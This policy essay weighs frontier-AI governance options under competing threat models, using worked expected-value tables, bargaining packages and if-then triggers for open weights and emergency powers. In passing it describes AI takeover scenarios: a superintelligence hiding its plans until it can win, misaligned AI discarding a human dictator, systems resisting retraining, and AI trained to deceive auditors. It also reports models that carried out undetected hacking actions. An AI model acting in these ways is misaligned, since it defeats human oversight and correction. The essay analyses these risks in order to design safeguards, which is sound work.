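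The main objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. The mathematician John Milnor proposed in 1954 that a rational choice should not depend on such irrelevant options, and *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities* lists minimax regret among the rules that fail this test. Suppose someone proposes giving the army a monopoly on frontier AI, with effects of +2, +20, −20 and −3. Its largest regret is 25, so it loses. But its +20 is now the best result under misuse, which increases every other option's regret there. The largest regret rises to 19 for tiered release but only to 15 for restriction, so restriction now wins. A lobbyist for restriction could therefore gain by proposing an extreme option and letting it fail.

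Another weakness of maximin and minimax regret is that they make little use of evidence. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) recounts that Savage criticised a version of maximin because someone who followed it might ignore even extensive information, and that he preferred minimax regret. Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw. In the worked example, both rules favour tiered release even if misuse is 99% certain, although restriction would then be worth nearly 5 and tiered release only 1.

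### When the compromise loses

Tiered release has been robust so far because its value in the table is +1 under every threat model, not because it lies between the other two policies.

Suppose the vetted organisations are careless and a criminal group steals a dangerous model from one of them. The attackers now have the weights, but ordinary defenders, who would have had them under open release, do not. Officials may also have prepared less because they trusted the tests. The effect of tiered release under misuse could then be −7, worse than open release.

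| | Value at equal credences | Largest regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 11 | −6 |
| Restriction | −0.5 | 11 | −6 |
| Leaky tiered release | −1 | 12 | −7 |

Tiered release now loses on all three rules. If its effect under misuse were −4, the rules would lead to different choices. Open release would win at equal credences, averaging 0 against −0.25 for tiered release, but tiered release would have the smallest regret (9) and the best worst case (−4).

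One should therefore find out whether a compromise works before supporting it on principle. Whether tiered release works depends on fairly ordinary matters, such as how secure the vetted laboratories are and how good the tests are. People who disagree about threat models can often investigate these together.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for disputes like this, called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that analysts usually predict the future and then look for the best response. When people dispute the prediction, this tends to produce gridlock, because they argue about forecasts instead of solutions. When people trust a wrong prediction, they choose a plan that fails.

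In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed plan, test it in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, and look for what distinguishes the cases where it fails. They then ask what someone would have to believe to reject the plan.

A 2007 debate in the US Congress shows how useful this can be. After the attacks of September 2001, the government had agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks, and Congress had to decide whether to continue. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain assumptions and found that the result depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and on how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured owners. The two agencies had assumed it would pay them nothing. At almost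 any other level of compensation, the programme saved money, and Congress renewed it.

This was a sign flip that depended on one questionable assumption, and the experts hadn't noticed how much depended on it.

One can apply the same idea to the worked example by trying all 286 ways of dividing credence among the four threat models in steps of ten percentage points.

| | Divisions in which its expected value is positive | Divisions in which it is the best policy |
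|---|---|---|
| Open release | 144 | 100 |
| Restriction | 118 | 76 |
| Tiered release (original version) | 286 | 102 |

In the remaining eight divisions, tiered release ties for best. It always does some good, but it is the best choice only slightly more often than open release. Whether it is the most robust policy therefore depends on whether "robust" means acceptable everywhere or best as often as possible.

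Running the analysis backward also narrows the dispute, from whether AI should be open to how likely misuse is relative to power concentration. If credence in fast takeoff is fixed at 0.2 and in gradual disempowerment at 0.1, misuse and power concentration share the other 0.7. Tiered release is then best when credence in misuse is between about 0.22 and 0.46. Supporters of restriction must argue that misuse is at least about twice as likely as power concentration, and supporters of open release that it is less than half as likely.

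*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making for frontier AI because current policies lack proper plans for failure and are based on the assumption that developers will remain in control. But RAND's method needs a model that connects actions to results. A water agency has good models of rainfall and demand, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI coup, so analysts would be testing AI policies against thousands of combinations of guesses. Counting cases also gives weight to whatever the analysts chose to include, which is the same problem that equal credences have. The method is still good for finding the assumption on which a policy depends, as in the insurance case, but it can't show how likely that assumption is to be true.

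### Imprecise credences

Another response is to admit that one has no exact credence. Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about an action's consequences. In the simple kind, the unknown effects are symmetrical. Moving one's hand might lead to a hurricane, but so might keeping it still, and there is no reason to think either is more likely. These possibilities cancel out, so one can ignore them.

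In the complex kind, there are serious arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves's example is charity that saves children's lives, which may also affect the size of the population. People have reasonable arguments about whether that effect is good or bad, and these don't cancel out just because both exist. The dispute over threat models is much more like the complex kind, since laboratory tests, the history of coups and data on wages are very different sorts of evidence.

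Greaves explores the idea that in such cases a rational person should hold a whole set of probability estimates instead of a single one. For the worked example, the set might consist of the three rows of credences in the expected-value table. Each policy is best on one of them, so what a person may do depends on how one extends the rule of maximising expected value:

- On a liberal rule, a policy is permissible unless another does better on every estimate in the set. All three policies are then permissible.
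- On a restrictive rule, a policy is permissible only if no other does better on any estimate. None of the three is then permissible.
- On a third rule, it is indeterminate whether any of the three is permissible, because the estimates disagree.

Greaves thinks the third is the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable. If people know that two options are equally good, they can pick one at random without worrying. Here they don't know that, so picking at random feels irresponsible. This explains the discomfort, but it doesn't help a minister choose between policies.

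Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, objects that sets of credences are as arbitrary as the single credences they replace. If a credence of 0.5 in misuse seems arbitrary, so does a range from 0.1 to 0.5, because somebody had to choose its endpoints. Carr argues that a person should instead be uncertain about what to believe, which is a way of having precise credences. Greaves also accepts that ordinary precise credences may be correct.

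In practice, a range is still worth reporting. An adviser who tells a minister that restriction is worth between −3.2 and +1.4, depending on which experts are right, conveys the risk much better than one who averages the three estimates and reports about −0.8.

### Dividing resources between worldviews

Someone with a budget can divide it among several views. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky explains why the foundation he then led, the Open Philanthropy Project, gave money to causes as different as animal welfare and preventing global catastrophes. He calls this approach worldview diversification, where a worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving.

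His argument depends on diminishing returns. He guesses that for causes like these, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best one achieves 10 units, while splitting it equally achieves 14. So spreading the money can maximise expected value even for someone who is sure which worldview is best.

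Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, suggests dividing money among worldviews according to one's credence in each, how much is at stake if it is right, and "fairness agreements". These are agreements that people with different values would make before they knew who would be rich. They might promise that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on the others' causes. In Karnofsky's example, a rich person who keeps this promise gives up about half of what the money could have done for their own cause, and everyone else gains far more.

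Splitting money between worldviews works well for AI safety budgets. A foundation can pay for vaccine research, alignment research, coup prevention and studies of how AI affects wages, and none of these interferes much with the others. The main condition is that the worldviews have roughly similar expected value. If one's is thousands of times higher, diminishing returns won't make up the difference.

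Hedging works badly for laws that have opposite effects. A government could publish every second frontier model and restrict the rest, but if the effects halved, the results in the worked example would be 0, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, which are never better than doing nothing. In practice the results would probably be worse, because attackers need only one capable model. Likewise, a foundation that paid one group to campaign for open weights and another to campaign against them would waste most of its money.

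### How bad is each catastrophe?

All these rules, including those that don't use probabilities, need severity weights because they compare effects under different threat models. The weight on power concentration is particularly disputed. In the forum post introducing Forethought's report on coups, Davidson argued that even if a takeover by a person or small group were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, preventing it would be a strong priority because so few people work on it.

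A critic replied that this doesn't follow if one kind of takeover prevents the other. A dictator who had taken over would end much of the race that makes an AI takeover likely. If an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover a tenth of it, a human takeover that removed the risk of an AI takeover would be an improvement whenever that risk was above 10%. The critic thought most people who have studied AI risk put it above 10%.

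Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of the report, agreed that the risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, partly because the coup would end the race within that country. His other reason was that if AI systems powerful enough to take over a country do so and then hand control to the person who gave the order, alignment has probably gone well. This second reason counts against the critic's conclusion, because the danger of AI takeover in that world was low anyway and the coup mostly replaced a good outcome.

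Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of AI takeover is 30% overall but only 5% in worlds where AI would obediently install a dictator, and that preventing the coup in those worlds would save 10% of the future's value. Preventing it is then worth the 5% risk of losing everything. If the risk in those worlds were also 30%, preventing the coup would do more harm than good.

Finnveden's argument requires a successful coup to be stronger evidence of good alignment than it is. Another reply pointed out that misaligned AI might find a human dictator useful for a while and discard him later. In a world where a coup happened, people had probably also neglected audits and security, which would have helped against misaligned AI.

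Davidson answered that most ways of preventing coups don't make an AI takeover more likely. Audits, protection against tampering and openness about AI capabilities reduce both risks. A coup attempt would also be dangerous in itself, because the plotters would have to train AI to deceive its auditors and then follow plans they didn't fully understand. This answer is convincing for those measures, but less so for the decision whether to have a single national project, which Davidson guesses would raise the risk of human takeover and lower the risk from misalignment. The critic's arithmetic matters a great deal for that decision, and Finnveden accepts that anyone using the one-tenth weight has to check each measure's effect on the risk of AI takeover.

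The weight could also be above one. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, suggests that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. But an AI system that seizes power is atypical, just as a dictator is. A commenter on the note adds that AI values are much more uncertain than human ones. If AI values could range from excellent to utterly alien, the systems that take over may come from the alien end, and could be worse than a human dictator even if AI is better than humans on average.

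In the worked example, cutting the weight on power concentration to a tenth of its original value makes restriction the best policy at equal credences, with 0.85 against 0.78 for tiered release. Doubling the original weight instead leads the person who gave misuse a credence of 0.5 to prefer tiered release, at 1.2 against 0.2 for restriction. That person originally preferred restriction, by 1.4 to 1.

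### Bargaining

People can agree on a policy without agreeing on credences or severity weights. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that researchers who disagree fundamentally about AI can still agree on shared foundations, such as better ways of measuring it. Its example is marginal risk, which experts largely accept as the way to judge the dangers of openness, even though they disagree about how large that risk is.

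Suppose a security official holds the misuse-heavy credences and a civil-liberties lawyer holds the concentration-heavy ones. The official values restriction at +1.4 and open release at −2.1. The lawyer values open release at +2.6 and restriction at −3.2. If they fight over the two policies and each has an even chance of getting the one they prefer, the expected value is −0.35 for the official and −0.3 for the lawyer. Tiered release is worth +1 to both. The official should refuse it only if at least 89% sure of getting restriction, and the lawyer only if at least 72% sure of getting open release.

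People who disagree about the probabilities can often do better by trading, because each can give up things that matter more to the other. For example, a law on releasing weights might have two clauses. One sets a fixed ceiling on biological capabilities, worth +2 under misuse and −1 under power concentration. The other assigns the vetting to several independent bodies, worth +2 under power concentration and −1 under misuse because more people handle dangerous models. Neither clause has any effect under the other two threat models.

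| | Ceiling | Several vetting bodies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security official | +0.8 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Civil-liberties lawyer | −0.3 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

Each of them would vote against one of the clauses if it were proposed alone, but both gain from the package. The package is also robust, since it is worth +1 under misuse and +1 under power concentration, although neither clause is robust by itself.

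A wider bargain would include people who mainly fear the other two threats. Each group could ask for what protects it most and give way where it expects to lose least:

| Main fear | Would ask for | Could accept in return |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | A power to halt automated AI research, including in government laboratories | Open release of models well behind the frontier |
| Misuse | A fixed ceiling on the biological capabilities of released models | Publication by default of everything below the ceiling |
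| Power concentration | Several vetting bodies, court approval for any halt, and restrictions that expire | Secrecy for the weights of models above the ceiling |
| Gradual disempowerment | Human decisions in courts and ministries, and a share of AI profits that governments can't easily stop | Wide access to strong models for private users |

Fear of a coup can also make people less willing to bargain. In the discussion of Forethought's report, a commenter warned that leaders who believe in the danger may install their own allies in the AI laboratories, so that anyone who seizes power will be on their side. The report answers that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections before they know who will be in a position to seize power. That argument is strongest while several companies and parties have a realistic chance of coming out ahead, and much weaker for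 a leader who already expects to win.

Some promises are also easier to break than others. Nobody can take the weights back if the official agrees to let developers publish a model, but a later government can extend a two-year restriction that the lawyer agrees to. The lawyer should therefore insist that the independent vetting bodies have their funding and legal powers before the restriction begins.

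## Can a decision wait for clearer evidence?

Even a good bargain is based on today's evidence, so a government that expects better evidence soon could delay the decision. The case for waiting depends on how likely the government is to learn something and which mistakes it could still correct.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a minister must decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights. As in the earlier example, publication is worth +5 if power concentration is the real danger and −6 if misuse is. The minister gives these credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Publishing now is worth

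0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = +0.6

so the minister's best guess favours it.

Suppose a year's research would show which danger is real, but the delay would cut the gain from 5 to 4. The minister could then publish only if power concentration proved to be the danger, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × 4, or +2.4. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

The research might not settle the question. In that case, publishing a year later would be worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, so waiting is worth 2.4 times the chance of learning the answer. Waiting is better than publishing now if that chance is above 25%.

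Waiting is better here because nobody can recall published weights. If the minister could withdraw the model after a year, and a year of misuse did only 1 unit of harm, publishing now would be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1, or +2.6, slightly more than waiting.

A year is probably too short to find out which threat model is right, but it may be long enough to answer a narrower question, such as whether a particular AI model helps untrained people make a pathogen. That answer could be enough to decide on the policy.

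### Which policies can people reverse?

| Policy | Can people reverse it? | Can people still adopt it after a delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | No: copies stay in circulation | Yes, though users may depend on closed services by then |
| Centralised project | Hard: the project may be strong enough to resist | Yes, but perhaps in a crisis and with weaker safeguards |
| Export controls on chips | Partly: repeal is easy, but a rival's new chip industry remains | Partly: chips already sold stay sold, though they age |
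| Fast deployment | Partly: a service can close in a day, but lost skills take years to rebuild | Yes, though attackers may have an equal model by then |
| Slowing development | Partly: research can resume, but officials may keep the power to stop it | Not once a takeoff is over |
| Obedient AI systems | Yes, if whoever controls them agrees | Perhaps not: systems with their own values may resist retraining |

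The case for waiting seems clearest for open weights, because publication is permanent and a delay can be lifted. But a delay requires someone with the power to withhold the weights, and governments seldom give up such powers. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later. Classified processes are especially durable because outsiders can't show that secrecy is no longer useful without seeing what it protects. Leicht expects security agencies' control over AI to grow step by step in the same way.

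Even a short restriction can have lasting effects. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, but according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the share price of a Chinese laboratory on an American trade blacklist roughly doubled afterwards. The letter warns that companies may turn to Chinese models if they fear sudden suspensions of American ones. A company that has rebuilt its software around a Chinese model may not switch back when the restriction is lifted.

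### Alexander's argument for waiting

In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people who worry about open weights should mostly wait for something to go wrong. His essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, makes the case in five steps:

1. Governments hate preparing for a threat but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once it strikes. His examples are the attacks of September 2001, Covid and the Hugging Face break-in.
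2. AI safety campaigners have limited influence. A fight against the companies that support open weights would use all of it up and still fail.
3. Campaigners should therefore press for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.
4. AI takeover is such a case. A superintelligent system would hide its plans until it was sure of winning, and the alignment research needed to stop it could take years.
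5. Misuse of open weights mostly isn't. Hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and AI would make their attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. The first two deaths would bring a ban.

Alexander still wants campaigners to be honest about what they expect. He also thinks open weights could keep people from becoming "corporate serfs", so supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

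The second step is advice for campaigners. A legislature that already has the votes to act doesn't need to save its influence for another cause, so for a government the argument depends on the other four steps.

### Do governments act after a first disaster?

The Hugging Face break-in only partly supports Alexander's first premise. The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* reports that two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Members of Congress responded within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes one bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models in a "loss-of-control scenario". But President Trump said "I don't want to restrict", and in mid-September Senator John Kennedy said an AI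 bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

The response has since grown. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But none of the bills was law nearly five months after the break-in. The break-in killed nobody, and a deadly event might bring faster action.

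None of this has restricted open weights. The government's review framework appears to leave them out, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because new restrictions might anger industry or Beijing. The suspension of Fable 5 in June shows that officials sometimes act before any disaster.

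A strong reaction to an event can also fail to address its cause. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 forum post, lists the conditions an event must meet to lead to prevention. It must come early enough and be sudden and surprising, people must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a policy ready. Covid caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths by the post's figures, yet societies have put in place few of the available protections against another pandemic.

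People might never learn that AI had helped to cause a pandemic. The origin of Covid is still in dispute, and an attacker who ran an open model on his own computer would leave no records with an AI company. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to identify the scientist it blamed, and a response that slow would be useless in a pandemic. Alexander expects a ban after the first two deaths, but he assumes that investigators would quickly find out that AI had helped the killer.

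### Will a small disaster come first?

Alexander himself raises the best objection to his argument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that perhaps nobody will attempt one after AI can double an attack's effect but before it can multiply that effect by a thousand.

That interval is about nine doublings. If AI's contribution doubled every five months, which is IFP's estimate for hacking, nine doublings would take 45 months. With one attempted attack every two years on average, the chance of at least one attempt in that time would be 85%. If AI's contribution doubled every month, the chance would be only 31%. Alexander replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. With four times as many attempts, the 31% would rise to 78%. These figures overstate the protection, though, because an attempt late in the interval leaves no time to respond.

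He also expects damage from hacking to alarm governments before anyone carries out a serious biological attack. That is plausible, but an American ban would not bind Chinese developers or remove models attackers had already downloaded.

A gradual rise in deaths fits poisons and anthrax, which don't normally spread between people, better than it fits contagious diseases. If each patient infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak dies out after about ten cases for every initial one, but if each infects 1.1, it can keep growing. A small gain in an attacker's skill could therefore make the difference between an unnoticed failure and a pandemic. Waiting for a first disaster is a reasonable policy for most hacking, but a bad one for contagious pathogens.

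Alexander is probably right that AI takeover calls for early action, though there may be warning signs first. Weaker systems may misbehave openly, as OpenAI's models arguably did in July, before stronger ones learn to hide it. These signs help only if someone notices them in time, and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI had seemingly failed to detect its models' activity as it happened. Uuk and colleagues caution that people may be unable to detect the worst incidents, trace them to AI or recover from them.

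### Coups and slow losses of influence

A coup seems to meet Alexander's test for the same reasons as an AI takeover does, though he doesn't apply the test to power concentration. Plotters hide until they are ready, and if they succeed, they control the courts, legislature and army that would otherwise respond.

A failed attempt to seize power could serve as a warning. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. Parliament voted it down within hours, and he later lost his office. Lawmakers were able to vote partly because some soldiers were reluctant to keep them out of the chamber. An army of obedient AI systems would follow orders to keep them out, so the first attempt with such an army might succeed and leave no chance to correct the mistake. Limits on military AI therefore have to come before anyone deploys it widely.

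Waiting for a misuse disaster also makes power concentration more likely, because laws passed in a crisis tend to strengthen the executive, as Leicht warns. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power", however good the intentions behind it. Alexander's approach thus has little downside if the main danger is misuse by hackers, but a large one if the main danger is what a president would do with the resulting ban.

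Gradual disempowerment may never produce a first disaster. Wages' share of national income could fall by half a percentage point a year for twenty years without a single day that anyone would call a crisis. Reversing the loss would get harder each year as people's leverage shrank. Governments can put off the most costly limits on automation, but they need to decide now which indicator to track and what level would make them act.

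### Rules that change with the evidence

An if-then commitment is a commitment made in advance to take a specific action if specific evidence appears. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a form in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. This lets people who disagree about when a capability will arrive agree on what to do when it does.

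Anthropic has tried this since 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, with mixed results. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it switched on for some models in May 2025. But the policy's thresholds were much harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such trials finish.

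Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. This was the policy's most demanding promise, and one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the change but thinks it more honest to drop a commitment openly than to break it silently. The promise that survived was one a company could keep even if its competitors did not, which suggests that more demanding commitments need to be laws that bind competitors too.

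Setting lower thresholds for action can partly make up for slow measurement. If a dangerous ability doubles every five months and a study takes ten, newer models will be about four times as capable by the time the results arrive. The threshold should then be about a quarter of the level people fear.

If a law has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to renew it, rather than its opponents needing one to repeal it. This helps end powers that governments would otherwise keep, but it is far from reliable. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended them briefly and then made fourteen permanent. An expiry date works better if the law also requires a public review beforehand, so that legislators know how officials have used the power.

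### A trigger for open weights

A rule for biological risk could have two independent institutes fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, then give it to untrained volunteers, who would attempt a harmless stand-in for the hardest laboratory steps. The developer could publish the weights only if the institutes could show that fewer than 10% of volunteers would succeed.

If 2 out of 50 volunteers succeed, the observed rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, so the weights stay private. If 8 out of 200 succeed, the observed rate is still 4%, but the plausible maximum falls to about 8%, so the developer can publish. A law needs a rule for inconclusive results, and this one requires the developer to wait because publication is permanent.

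Measurement lag does less harm here than in Anthropic's case, because the weights don't leave the company until the trial ends. In the meantime, the developer can sell monitored access. Models clearly weaker than one that has already passed could skip the trial.

Officials might try to suppress a model by never finishing its tests, so after six months the decision should pass to a court or to an institute in another country. The institutes should also review the 10% limit every year. They could raise it if DNA screening and vaccines improve, but raising it should require stronger evidence than lowering it.

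### A trigger for state control

The same approach can limit an emergency power to stop AI research. Suppose there are three independent evaluators, one of whom reports to the legislature. The government may act only if two of them confirm that a model has escaped its developer's control and attacked outside systems, or that AI progress has reached four times its old rate without faster growth in compute. It may then stop named research workloads, including any in its own laboratories. It must publish its reasons within a week, and a court must review the order within two weeks. The order ends on day 60 unless the legislature votes to extend it.

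Several of these limits resemble those proposed in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It would allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. It warns that under the current secret process, an administration could give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. A president who ignores the courts could violate any trigger, but the violation would be obvious if the trigger were published.

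The suspension of Fable 5 would not have met this test, because nobody had shown that the model had escaped or attacked anything. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because it rested on no agreed threshold. The Hugging Face break-in probably would have met the test, but OpenAI announced it on 21 July, eight days after the hacking had stopped. The government might therefore have been too late to use the power unless the law also required developers to report such incidents within a day or two.
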